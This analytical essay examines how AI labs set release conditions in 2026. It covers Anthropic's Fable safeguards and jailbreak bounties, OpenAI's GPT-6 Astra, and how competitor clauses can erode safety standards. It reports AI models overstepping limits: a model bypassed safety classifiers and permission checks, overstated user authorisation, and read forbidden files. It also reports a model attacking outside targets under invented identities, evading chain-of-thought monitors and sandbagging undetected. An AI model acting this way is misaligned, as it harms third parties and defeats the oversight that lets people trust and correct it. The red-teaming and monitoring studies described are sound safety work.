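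Anthropic's launch announcements for Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 don't include results from the trial, such as how many attacks the safeguards stopped or how many harmless requests they refused. The closest is a laboratory test in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, in which an automated attacker tried to get each model to complete a set of short hacking tasks. It succeeded on 73% of them with Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5.

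The safeguards on Opus 4.7 therefore stopped at most about a quarter of the tasks. Some of the tasks were simple and also had defensive uses, and Anthropic may have set the safeguards loosely because the model was less dangerous. But they were plainly too weak for a Mythos-class model. The point of the trial was to find that out on a weaker model, and the test suggests that the safeguards improved greatly within eight weeks. However, Anthropic published these figures only on the day it released Fable, so until then nobody outside the company could follow its progress towards the condition.

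### Seven days in June

Anthropic described the safeguards it needed four times between April and June, and both the standard and the reported progress changed each time.

| Date | What Anthropic said it needed | What it said about progress |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | "Progress" on safeguards that block the most dangerous outputs | It would try them first on an Opus model |
| May 28 | "Stronger cyber safeguards" | "Swift progress", with release expected "in the coming weeks" |
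| June 2 | "Highly robust safeguards" | It had "yet to develop" them |
| June 9 | Safeguards "strong enough to reliably prevent misuse" | They were "now robust enough for a general release" |

The last two statements are hard to reconcile. On June 2 Anthropic added that, to its knowledge, no other AI developer had such safeguards either, and called making them "a major challenge", yet it was selling the model a week later. In its June 9 announcement, Anthropic also described its April condition as safeguards "strong enough to reliably prevent misuse", although in the April announcement it had asked only for progress.

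Anthropic's critics can point out that the company told customers roughly when to expect the model five days before it wrote that the necessary safeguards didn't exist. It forecast a release in "the coming weeks" on May 28, when it launched Opus 4.8, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026) reported this the same day. A lab that has announced a date has a reason to find its safeguards adequate when the date arrives. Anthropic was also approaching a valuation of $1 trillion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Opus 4.8 is its most honest AI model yet*, so it had more to lose from a delay.

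The system card shows that the safeguards were well advanced by June 2. By June 5, testers in a public bounty programme had tried about 100,000 times to defeat a similar set. Trajectory Labs, an outside company, took five days to adapt an attack to the version that Anthropic launched, so that version probably existed by about June 4. "Yet to develop" could have meant that the safeguards were unfinished or still being tested, but few readers would have understood from it that the safeguards were days from launch.

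On a more favourable reading, Anthropic still lacked the safeguards it had described on June 2, but had found that it could release Fable with less precise ones. On June 2 it said the safeguards had to be both strong and precise, stopping attackers without getting in the way of defenders. Fable's were strong, but Anthropic tuned them to block a good deal of harmless work so that it could release the model "both safely and quickly". It left most serious security work to vetted users of Mythos 5.

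When Fable's safeguards detect a hacking request, Opus 4.8 answers instead, and in Anthropic's tests Fable performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on hacking tasks. As long as the safeguards work, Anthropic has given ordinary customers a Mythos-class model for everything except hacking.

A weaker defence is that Anthropic kept its word about Mythos Preview. It said in April that it didn't plan to make that model generally available, and it never has. But the model under Fable is slightly better at hacking, producing a working exploit in 88.4% of trials on a version of the Firefox test, compared with 70.8% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic has therefore released an equally dangerous model behind Fable's safeguards, and the safety of the release depends entirely on how well those safeguards work.

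In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards by moving staff from other teams. Supporters can say this is why the safeguards improved so fast, while critics can say it suggests the company was working to a deadline.

### The launch evidence

Anthropic wasn't obliged to add the hacking safeguards either. Under a separate set of company rules, it places models in one of two tiers of hacking risk, and it put Mythos 5 in the lower one. According to the system card, the company chose to add the safeguards because the model did so well in its tests. It also required business customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so it could look for attacks that the automated systems had missed.

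The classifiers worked well against users who didn't try to evade them. They flagged 407 of 410 runs of a demanding exploit-writing test, though only after 27 exchanges on average. Anthropic said Opus 4.8 steps in during less than 5% of sessions. That figure measures the inconvenience to customers and doesn't show whether a determined attacker could get through.

The bounty programme was the main evidence on that question. Anthropic announced that it had found no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours, but the system card shows that nearly all of those hours were spent attacking a different model. The public competition used Opus 4.8 with safeguards similar to Fable's. Participants made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic believed took around 1,000 hours, and found two jailbreaks, each of which worked only on a single, fairly simple task. A private competition on Fable itself drew 2,000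 submissions, none of which jailbroke the model.

At the public competition's rate of 36 seconds per attempt, 2,000 submissions come to only 20 hours. The difference matters because a short search with no result rules out much less than a long one. If testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate of λ per hour, the chance that they find none in H hours is

e^(−λH)

This falls to 5% when λH is about 3. After 1,000 hours without success, we can be 95% confident that equally skilled testers working in the same way would need at least 333 hours on average to find one. After 20 hours, the figure is about 7 hours. A hundred equally skilled attackers could put in 333 hours in an afternoon. These figures are pessimistic limits, not estimates, and the Opus 4.8 results are some evidence about Fable because the safeguards were so similar. But Anthropic acknowledged that the safeguards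 weren't identical, and that participants couldn't automate their attacks as heavily as real criminals might.

The testers' skill mattered more than the number of hours they spent. Anthropic gave the AI Security Institute the final version of Fable's safeguards, and within a few hours its testers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about offensive hacking. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack, but they could not get it to complete long attacks reliably. They were still working on this when Anthropic released the model. The institute warned that its testing time was compressed and that the results did not measure how Fable's safeguards compared with those of other models.

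Other testers, who mostly used Opus 4.8 with safeguards like Fable's, had mixed results. Trajectory Labs got the model to exploit a flaw in Firefox but couldn't find a universal jailbreak. Two more companies, 10a Labs and ALICE, couldn't get it to complete the tasks they attempted. Another partner tested Fable itself, which complied with none of the harmful single requests the partner tried.

Anthropic expected the safeguards to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts" and aimed to make any remaining jailbreaks slow and costly enough for its staff to catch them before attackers could use them widely. This was much more specific than anything Anthropic had said in April, and testers could have checked it, but it appeared in a document published on the day of the release. The institute's interim findings also covered only a little over two days of work, less than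 the several days Anthropic had specified.

The biology safeguards went beyond what Anthropic had thought necessary in April, when it wrote that the risk from new chemical and biological weapons would stay low even if it released Mythos Preview to everyone. By June it thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups. It still judged the model fell short of its threshold for new weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. Fable therefore passed most biology and chemistry questions, including harmless ones, to Opus 4.8.

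### What rivals had by June

No competitor had released a model as good at hacking as Mythos 5 when Fable went on sale. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 already had a strong reputation for finding flaws in April, as Willison noted. By June OpenAI had released GPT-5.5, which the AI Security Institute called the strongest fully public model it had tested but placed behind Mythos 5. In the exploit-writing test, Mythos 5 achieved 78% of the available goals and Mythos Preview 69%, compared with 40% for Opus 4.8 and 34% for GPT-5.5. On another hacking test, Mythos Preview completed 29.2% of its attempts and Meta's Muse Spark scored zero.

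Anthropic therefore couldn't have argued on June 9 that attackers already had an equivalent model, and it didn't. But on June 2 it had forecast that many developers would have Mythos-class models in six to twelve months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. Epoch AI's index suggests a similar date. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend in April, the trend would reach its level around November 2026, with a plausible range from July 2026 to May 2027. The index follows the best models, so it would presumably take longer for many developers to reach that level.

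By its own forecast, Anthropic could have worked on the safeguards for several more months before many rivals had comparable models. No rival's launch forced the release, but an expected launch can also put pressure on a lab. Waiting used up a lead that Anthropic thought would last a year at most, and the company would earn the most from a Mythos-class model while nobody else was selling one. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI was also moving towards the same arrangement, giving only vetted researchers and partners unrestricted access to its most capable hacking models.

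### The government's order

Anthropic switched off both models in response to a US government order it received at 5:21 pm Eastern time on June 12. The order relied on export-control powers and covered even the foreign nationals on Anthropic's staff. It cited national security without giving details. Anthropic objected that treating every narrow jailbreak as grounds for a recall would "essentially halt all new model deployments" by leading developers.

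Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. Fortune (2026) reported that a Commerce Department letter on June 26 cleared it for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers but did not mention Fable. The order had followed a report about Fable's safeguards, which mattered much less for a version that only vetted organisations could use. The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable returned worldwide the next day.

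In between, Anthropic had added its new classifier and promised the government closer cooperation, including early access to some future models, computing capacity for government testing and prompt notice of serious jailbreaks. Either change might have satisfied officials. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre had tried both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the old safeguards were probably not the whole problem. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the two weeks making sure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests. He might have meant the classifier, the promises or both.

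In its account, Anthropic names no standard that Fable had to meet before returning. The government was now withholding the model, and it had set no clearer release condition than Anthropic had in April. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, the government had also begun to restrict other companies' models, asking OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

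Anthropic blamed part of the dispute on the lack of any agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it began drafting a scale based on four questions:

- How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond the tools already available?
- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
- How much work does it take to turn it into a real attack?
- How easily can someone find or obtain it?

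Anthropic says the technique behind the order would score very low on the first, since much weaker models could do the same things. In early July, it published the draft for comment and invited researchers to submit hacking jailbreaks they found in Fable.

Anthropic reported that nobody had found a universal jailbreak by June 30. This was only modest evidence that the safeguards worked, because the public had been able to use the model for three of the preceding 21 days.

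### Later versions

Anthropic kept the arrangement for later models, offering a Fable version to everyone and a Mythos version to vetted users. It also extended the approach to its cheaper Opus line, describing Claude Opus 5.5 as the first Opus model to launch with safeguards similar to those on Fable 5.1, covering hacking, biology and attempts to copy the model's abilities. In April Anthropic had used an Opus model to try out safeguards for the Mythos class, and by Opus 5.5 the Opus line needed similar safeguards itself.

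The technical report on the 5.1 models described a different problem, in which the model itself got around restrictions. While monitoring its staff's use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These and some related incidents made up less than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, and in each the model seemed to be trying to finish the user's task. An outside tester also saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it wasn't supposed to access. Anthropic rated this incident low in severity. The April condition required safeguards to block dangerous outputs, and did not mention a model that might bypass the safeguards on its own.

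## What did OpenAI and Google do with their restricted models later in 2026?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, 27 days after warning that the model might reach the highest level on the company's scale of hacking ability. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI could not release Astra until it judged the safeguards good enough, whereas no rule had required Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview. In late October, Google opened Gemini 4 Carbon only to selected users.

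### From warning to release

On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, a conclusion its staff had reached the night before. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, and said it would work with government agencies and safety organisations to test the model. It set no release condition beyond the framework's.

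After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results, on its newest models for two weeks. It disclosed the pause on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its largest planned training run was still on hold. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI had never before paused development work over safety.

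Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, did not pause. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, Anthropic had argued days earlier that its safeguards were solid enough that it did not need to slow down. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that both companies were slowing some releases or starting them with selected partners, but neither was stopping.

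OpenAI restarted the large training run on August 28, rated Astra Critical on September 1 and released it two days later. The company said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release over several weeks. None of its announcements gave the originally planned launch date, so outsiders can't tell how long the safeguards delayed the model.

OpenAI also had commercial reasons to finish quickly. Anthropic was already selling Claude Fable 5.1, one of the models OpenAI compared Astra with at launch (Patience, 2026, *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*). To save computing capacity, OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan by September 11 because demand for Astra was so high (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*).

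### What would have failed the test?

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks before either a High or a Critical model is released. The Critical rating added requirements during development but did not raise the standard for launch.

The framework doesn't set a numerical threshold for "sufficiently". Astra resisted 91.5% of the jailbreak attempts in OpenAI's main test, but if it had resisted only 80%, OpenAI could have cited its other safeguards and reached the same verdict without contradicting its policy. GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model that OpenAI released later in September, scored 79.8%, although OpenAI rated its hacking ability only High.

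OpenAI is more precise about when a model becomes dangerous. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives numerical thresholds for its biology tests, several based on the scores of human experts. On one set of virology questions, the threshold is 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, and Astra scored about 56%. OpenAI treated Astra as having High ability in biology because it passed three of the four thresholds used as signs of that level. For safeguards, OpenAI mostly compared Astra's results with those of earlier models.

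Resisting jailbreaks better than an earlier model is a weak standard when the new model can do more harm. The success rate of jailbreak attempts fell from 41% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for Astra, a factor of about 4.8. If a successful jailbreak of Astra could do ten times as much harm, the expected harm per attempt would still roughly double. Nobody has a reliable figure for the harm, but OpenAI's Critical rating implies it has risen.

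### OpenAI's own tests

The jailbreak figures come from a fixed set of prompts written by AI attackers, which OpenAI had instructed to get past earlier GPT models. OpenAI acknowledges that this makes a low score likely for those models, so the gap between 59% and 91.5% probably exaggerates how much the safeguards improved. But half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used in training, which is some evidence that Astra can resist unfamiliar attacks. The 95% confidence interval for Astra's score is 88.4% to 94.4%.

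OpenAI ran this test on the model alone, without the classifiers and account checks that protect the product. An attacker would have to beat those too, but could also try many times. If each attempt on the bare model had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be

1 − 0.915ⁿ

If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 59% after 10 attempts and 90% after 26. Real attempts aren't independent, because a method that fails once will often fail again. Still, the refusal rate for single prompts is a poor measure of how long the complete set of safeguards would withstand a persistent attacker. OpenAI's own search for new jailbreaks found some that got the model to help develop exploits. OpenAI added protections against them and continued testing.

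Astra also never attacked the off-limits services OpenAI had planted in its simulated hacking test. OpenAI created this test after the Hugging Face break-in, so it mainly covers a failure the company had already seen. On September 9, six days after the launch, OpenAI expanded the system card's discussion of limitations, cautioning that an absence of failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

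OpenAI designed, ran and graded both tests. Its leadership also decided that the safeguards were sufficient, drawing on an internal report more detailed than the public system card.

### What outside testers found

Several outside organisations also tested Astra before launch. The table compares some of their results with OpenAI's.

| Test | Tester | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused jailbreak prompts about hacking | OpenAI | 91.5% | 59.0% |
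| Attacked planted off-limits services | OpenAI | 0% | 55.4% |
| Attacked outside targets when instructions didn't mention the internet | AI Security Institute | 12% | Not reported |
| Attacked outside targets when instructions ruled out the internet | AI Security Institute | 0.4% | Not reported |
| Falsified data in a simulated research task | Apollo Research | 0.17% | 36% |
| Refused biology requests that it should refuse | SecureBio | 82.9% | 66.2% |

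The AI Security Institute produced the least favourable result. It gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where someone seemed to have left the internet connected by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra took malicious actions against targets outside the exercise. In some cases it invented identities and made useful contributions to an open-source project so that the project's developers would later accept malicious code. When the instructions explicitly ruled out using the internet, Astra still took malicious actions against outside targets in 2 of 500 runs.

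No real system was at risk, and Astra often considered that the environment might be fake. The institute didn't know how much that had influenced Astra's behaviour and was still investigating when OpenAI published the results. But if OpenAI had made release conditional on Astra never attacking off-limits targets, Astra would have passed OpenAI's test and failed the institute's. OpenAI published both results and released the model, relying on the overall improvement across its alignment tests.

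Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days to test Astra. It found that Astra falsified data far less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it was allowed to reason. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence in either direction.

Four private companies searched for jailbreaks. OpenAI let them see which safeguard had blocked each attempt, information that ordinary users don't get. None of the companies found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. This is reassuring, but OpenAI didn't name the companies or say how many hours they spent, so outsiders can't judge how thorough the search was.

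The testing company Irregular measured Astra's hacking ability, not its safeguards. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's own experts found more cause for concern when Astra, working without human guidance, broke into a hardened browser in 41 hours. In another test, it gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

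OpenAI could have cited Irregular's result, rated Astra only High, and avoided the extra requirements during development. It chose the stricter rating, which is good evidence that commercial pressure did not determine its assessment of the danger. The assessment of the safeguards is harder to check because the standard was so loose.

### A model that is harder to monitor

One of Astra's safeguards is a monitor that reads its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. The monitor works only if that reasoning is informative, and Astra is much better than earlier models at controlling what it writes there. When OpenAI asked models to follow a rule about their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words, Astra succeeded in 60.9% of medium-length cases, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

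OpenAI also told each model to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide this. A monitor reading their reasoning caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate mistakes but under 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried this secretly, the company "would likely be unable to catch it reliably". A lab that can't detect deliberate underperformance has less reason to trust any test of what a model can do, including tests that a release condition depends on.

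Astra evaded the monitor mostly when OpenAI had instructed it to, and monitors that could also see its actions often did much better. OpenAI decided that better alignment, meaning the model was less inclined to break restrictions, outweighed the loss in monitoring. For future models, OpenAI says it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it has new ways to show that they are aligned. This is close to a release condition, but OpenAI hasn't stated the limit.

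OpenAI later proposed a similar rule for the whole industry, under which labs would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before crossing agreed thresholds. The first check would be on how well people can monitor a model. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI did not specify the threshold or how a lab would pass the check.

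### What ordinary customers didn't get

At launch, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work, though OpenAI planned to expand access through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Organisations can apply on behalf of their teams, and individuals can apply after verifying their identity.

With the standard safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of test requests to build a working exploit that proves a flaw is real. With Daybreak Blue, it completed 92%. For authorised attacks on a company's own systems, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%. The restriction therefore withholds much of what made the model Critical, provided that the safeguards hold and the vetting works.

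The strongest argument that the release was principled is that OpenAI found the model dangerous in one area and kept most of that ability from the general public, even though it expected the safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work. But OpenAI has set no clear condition for widening access. It said it aimed to allow more advanced work through "more precise safeguards" and stronger verification, without defining how precise the safeguards had to be.

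### Rewriting the rule while Astra waited

On August 18, OpenAI promised to "evolve" its Preparedness Framework while it was still deciding whether it could release Astra under that framework. It wrote that it needed a broader approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". If OpenAI finished the revision before releasing Astra, the drafters could know how the model had performed and might fit the framework to it, perhaps without meaning to. If the revision came later, OpenAI would be releasing its most dangerous model under a framework it had already called too narrow.

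OpenAI took the second course. Its definition of Critical hacking ability was the same on September 3 as on August 7, and it judged the safeguards by the framework's existing wording. There is no sign that OpenAI lowered the written standard for Astra, and it had little need to, because the standard already let it decide what was sufficient.

The changes OpenAI announced in August mostly added requirements. The 2025 framework mainly covers deployment, and the company now wanted stronger evidence of alignment throughout training. It applied some of the new rules to Astra before rewriting the framework. For example, Astra had to pass alignment tests before OpenAI's staff could use it, and then went through a period of restricted use.

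OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" and was still working on a framework to make the practice official. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's obligations under Californian and European law and doesn't replace the Preparedness Framework.

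OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, explains how the company handles a model at three stages: research, use by staff, and release to customers. OpenAI has introduced safety cases, and a model must pass through a review before it moves from one stage to the next. The first review could matter more than it seems to, because OpenAI usually has no launch to postpone and no customers waiting at that point, so an objection does the company less harm. OpenAI has much more to lose from a delay at the second review.

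A review restrains a lab only if the reviewers can block a release. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, its leadership can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, although a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI could therefore add several reviews and still leave the final choice to the executives responsible for its revenue.

### The second pause

OpenAI again stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. The pause began less than three weeks after the company's most important launch of the year, and OpenAI later said that pausing had hurt it competitively. Together with the two-week pause in the summer, this counts against the argument that no lab can slow down while its rivals continue.

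The pause delayed future models, but OpenAI kept launching products and earning money from existing models. On September 22 it released GPT-6 Sol and a faster model, GPT-6 Luna. A week later it added a section to Astra's system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra.

A release condition is harder for a lab to keep, because it delays a finished model that the lab could already be selling. The delay to Astra in August is better evidence that OpenAI would hold back a finished model, but the length of that delay is unknown. Neither pause shows how OpenAI would behave if its safeguards needed another six months. At a staff meeting in September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was already discussing a voluntary pause coordinated with rival labs, according to Siddiqui, who thought agreement might be difficult to reach.

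### Gemini 4 Carbon

On October 28 Google opened Gemini 4 Carbon to selected users only, which made it a withheld model at launch. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, ranked it first that month on its general index of AI ability. The limited access doesn't by itself show that Google considered the model dangerous. Google might have been short of computing capacity or wanted a few customers to find faults before a wider launch.

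Google might also have been waiting for internal approval of a safety case, which its Frontier Safety Framework requires for some dangerous models. Each explanation implies a different condition for wider access: more computing capacity, fewer faults or an approved safety case. Unless Google says which condition applies, outsiders can't tell whether a later general release has met it.

Because Carbon ranked first, Google could not easily have argued on October 28 that the public already had an equally capable model. It could use that argument for releasing Carbon once a rival overtook it, even if Carbon and its safeguards had not changed. But a general ranking would be weak evidence for the claim, because two models with similar overall scores can differ greatly in how much they help an attacker.

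## Should a release condition depend on what rivals do?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all refer to other developers in their safety policies. A competitor clause is a passage that changes a lab's obligations according to what rivals do. Labs have good reason to include one, because the harm a release can do depends partly on what attackers can already get elsewhere. But two labs with such clauses can each cite the other and end up with weaker safeguards than either would have accepted alone.

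### OpenAI's four checks

The clause in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which dates from April 2025, applies when another developer develops or releases a model with High or Critical ability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower the safeguards it requires in that area of risk, such as biology or hacking, if it meets four conditions:

- It must "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done.
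- It must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- It must publicly acknowledge the change.
- It must keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), mentions only a rival that releases such a model. The framework itself also covers a rival that develops one without releasing it, although an unreleased model is no use to attackers unless somebody steals it.

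Rivals cannot affect how OpenAI rates a model's biological abilities. A model counts as High if it gives novices meaningful help beyond what the tools available in 2021 could provide, so OpenAI can't give it a lower rating just because other models in 2026 are equally dangerous. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons similarly compares models with the best AI of 2023. The competitor clause affects only the safeguards OpenAI requires once it has rated a model as dangerous.

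OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the clause. When its Safety Advisory Group decides whether the safeguards for a launch are sufficient, it considers "the baseline risk from other deployments", and the four checks don't apply to that judgment. The group could accept weaker safeguards because a similar model is already on sale, and OpenAI would not have to announce this, since it would not have changed a requirement. According to the essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, "it's very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for misuse safeguards, so even OpenAI's staff may not be sure whether they have lowered the standard.

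### Anthropic's three scenarios

An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes three situations in which rivals' behaviour would give the company extra duties.

| Scenario | What Anthropic needs evidence of | What it must then do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model, and no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
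| Competitors have strong safety measures | Every competitor that has, or will soon have, a highly capable model can make such an argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, delaying as needed |
| General upleveling | A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay anything |

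In this policy, "highly capable" means past the threshold for automating AI research, so the first two scenarios don't cover a model that is dangerous only because it is good at hacking or biology. They would not have required Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview.

The two companies also treat uncertainty in opposite ways. OpenAI needs firm evidence about a rival before it can relax a requirement, so the requirement stands if it can't tell what the rival has done. Anthropic's extra duties begin only when it has "clear" or "strong" evidence, so they don't apply when it is unsure. It expects that it will often know too little about its rivals to tell which scenario it is in.

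Anthropic has a separate rule for arguments about marginal risk. If it finds that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and goes ahead partly because its own share of that risk is small, it must also use its Risk Report to compare its models and safeguards with its rivals', explain how the comparison affected the decision, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

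If the argument plays "a major role" in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide, and the board and the trust are only informed. Unlike OpenAI's clause, this rule involves people who don't run the company day to day. But Anthropic decides whether the argument's role was major, and the rule applies to approval of a Risk Report, not to individual releases.

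Google DeepMind's wording is the loosest of the three. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it presented its safeguards as recommendations for the industry and warned that it might adopt them only if other developers adopted similar ones. It did not say how many developers would have to do so, or what it would still do if they didn't.

### Several close rivals with weak safeguards

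Suppose Anthropic and two other labs have equally dangerous models, and the other two have weak safeguards. Anthropic has no lead, so the first scenario doesn't apply. The second doesn't either, because it requires every close competitor to be careful. The third might apply if a rival had one better safeguard, but it wouldn't require any delay. So nothing in the appendix would make Anthropic hold its model back.

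If OpenAI is the third lab, its clause would let it lower its requirements. It would have to remain more protective than "the other AI developer", but the clause doesn't specify which developer that means when there are several. OpenAI could compare itself with the least protective one and end up less careful than the rest.

This situation is plausible. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* gave failing grades to xAI (United States), DeepSeek (China) and Mistral (France). A company can get a failing grade without having a model near the frontier, but if even one such company were about to cross Anthropic's research threshold, the second scenario would probably no longer apply.

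Anthropic left this gap on purpose, arguing that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It says the careful developer would lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models, and the world might be less safe than if that developer had continued.

### The case for looking at rivals

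That collective-action argument has some force because safeguards are expensive. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing costs, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). A rival that skipped such monitoring could spend the same computing power on a better model.

However, the argument is much stronger for continuing to train models than for releasing them. A lab that withholds a finished model can still study it, use it internally and train the next one. The lab loses revenue, and a long enough delay might leave it unable to pay for the next model, but a delay of a few months is unlikely to stop it from competing. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general use and was still ahead of its rivals in hacking ability two months later.

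The leading lab also has the weakest grounds for claiming that its own caution would let a careless rival take the lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei warned of a commercially driven "race to the bottom" and called for slower progress. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf agreed about the race but pointed out that Amodei's company was winning it, and questioned whether the industry should regulate itself at all. Anthropic's first scenario partly meets this objection, since it would require the company to be more careful when it has a clear lead.

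The argument from marginal risk applies whether a lab is ahead or behind. If a rival has already released an equally capable model with no safeguards, most attackers will use that one. A second lab that keeps very strict safeguards may inconvenience security researchers and biologists while stopping few attacks. Releasing its model would do less harm than it would have before the rival's release, and a condition that ignored this change would sometimes withhold a useful model for almost no benefit.

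OpenAI's clause relies mainly on marginal risk, while Anthropic's first scenario relies on competitive position. The two lead to different results when a rival is close but hasn't released anything. Suppose Anthropic has a highly capable model whose safeguards need nine more months of work, and a rival will have a similar model in six. Anthropic's duty to delay could end after six months, or sooner if it decides that its lead is no longer significant. Attackers would be no better off at that point, because neither model would be public, but the safeguards would still need at least three more months of work.

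### How two labs can lower each other's standards

Suppose two labs, A and B, each promise safeguards that can stop 95% of attacks, and both have a clause like OpenAI's. If B rushes out a model and its safeguards turn out to stop only 90%, the clause would allow A to lower its own standard as long as it remains more protective than B.

If both labs can measure safeguards accurately, little goes wrong. A might go down to 91%, but B can't respond by using its own clause, because it is already less protective than A.

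But labs know less about their rivals' safeguards than about their own. A can read about jailbreaks that people have found in B's model, but it can't see how many attackers B catches and bans afterwards. Suppose each lab underestimates the other's safeguards by five percentage points and sets its own one point above its estimate. Then

new level = rival's true level − 5 + 1

and each lab ends up four points below the other while believing that it is one point above.

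| Step | Lab that changes its standard | Rival's true level | Lab's estimate of rival | Lab's new level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 90% | 85% | 86% |
| 2 | B | 86% | 81% | 82% |
| 3 | A | 82% | 77% | 78% |
| 4 | B | 78% | 73% | 74% |

Each lab can truthfully cite the other's last change to justify its own. After four steps, A lets through 22% of attacks instead of 5%, and B lets through 26% instead of 10%. The labs will keep loosening their safeguards as long as their error in judging each other's safeguards is larger than the margin they try to keep. OpenAI's second check, on overall risk, might stop them, but each lab could reason that attackers already have access to the other's less protected product.

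A fixed floor stops the process. Suppose both labs also promise never to go below 85%, whatever anyone else does. A goes down to 86% as before. B would go to 82% but has to stop at 85%. A then estimates B at 80% and would go to 81%, but it also has to stop at 85%. The floor works because it applies to each lab's own safeguards, which the lab can test, so mistakes about the rival no longer build on each other.

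If a rival releases a model with no safeguards, a lab that keeps a floor of minimum safeguards may lose customers while protecting few people. A lower floor makes this less common but allows more harm before the floor takes effect. Even so, a lab that wants its release condition to take account of rivals should have a floor, because without one it could weaken the condition to match its most pessimistic guess about a competitor's safeguards.

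### Why being safer than a rival isn't enough

OpenAI's clause requires it both to stay ahead of the rival and to avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk. A lab can do the first without the second, because an attacker who fails with one model can try another. If A stops a share *a* of attackers, B stops a share *b*, and the two sets of safeguards fail independently, the share of attackers who get past at least one is

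1 − *ab*

The share is 14.5% when A is at 95% and B is at 90%. If A drops to 91%, it is still more protective than B, but the share rises by a quarter, to 18.1%. After all four steps in the table, the share would be 42%, compared with 28% if both labs had stopped at 85%.

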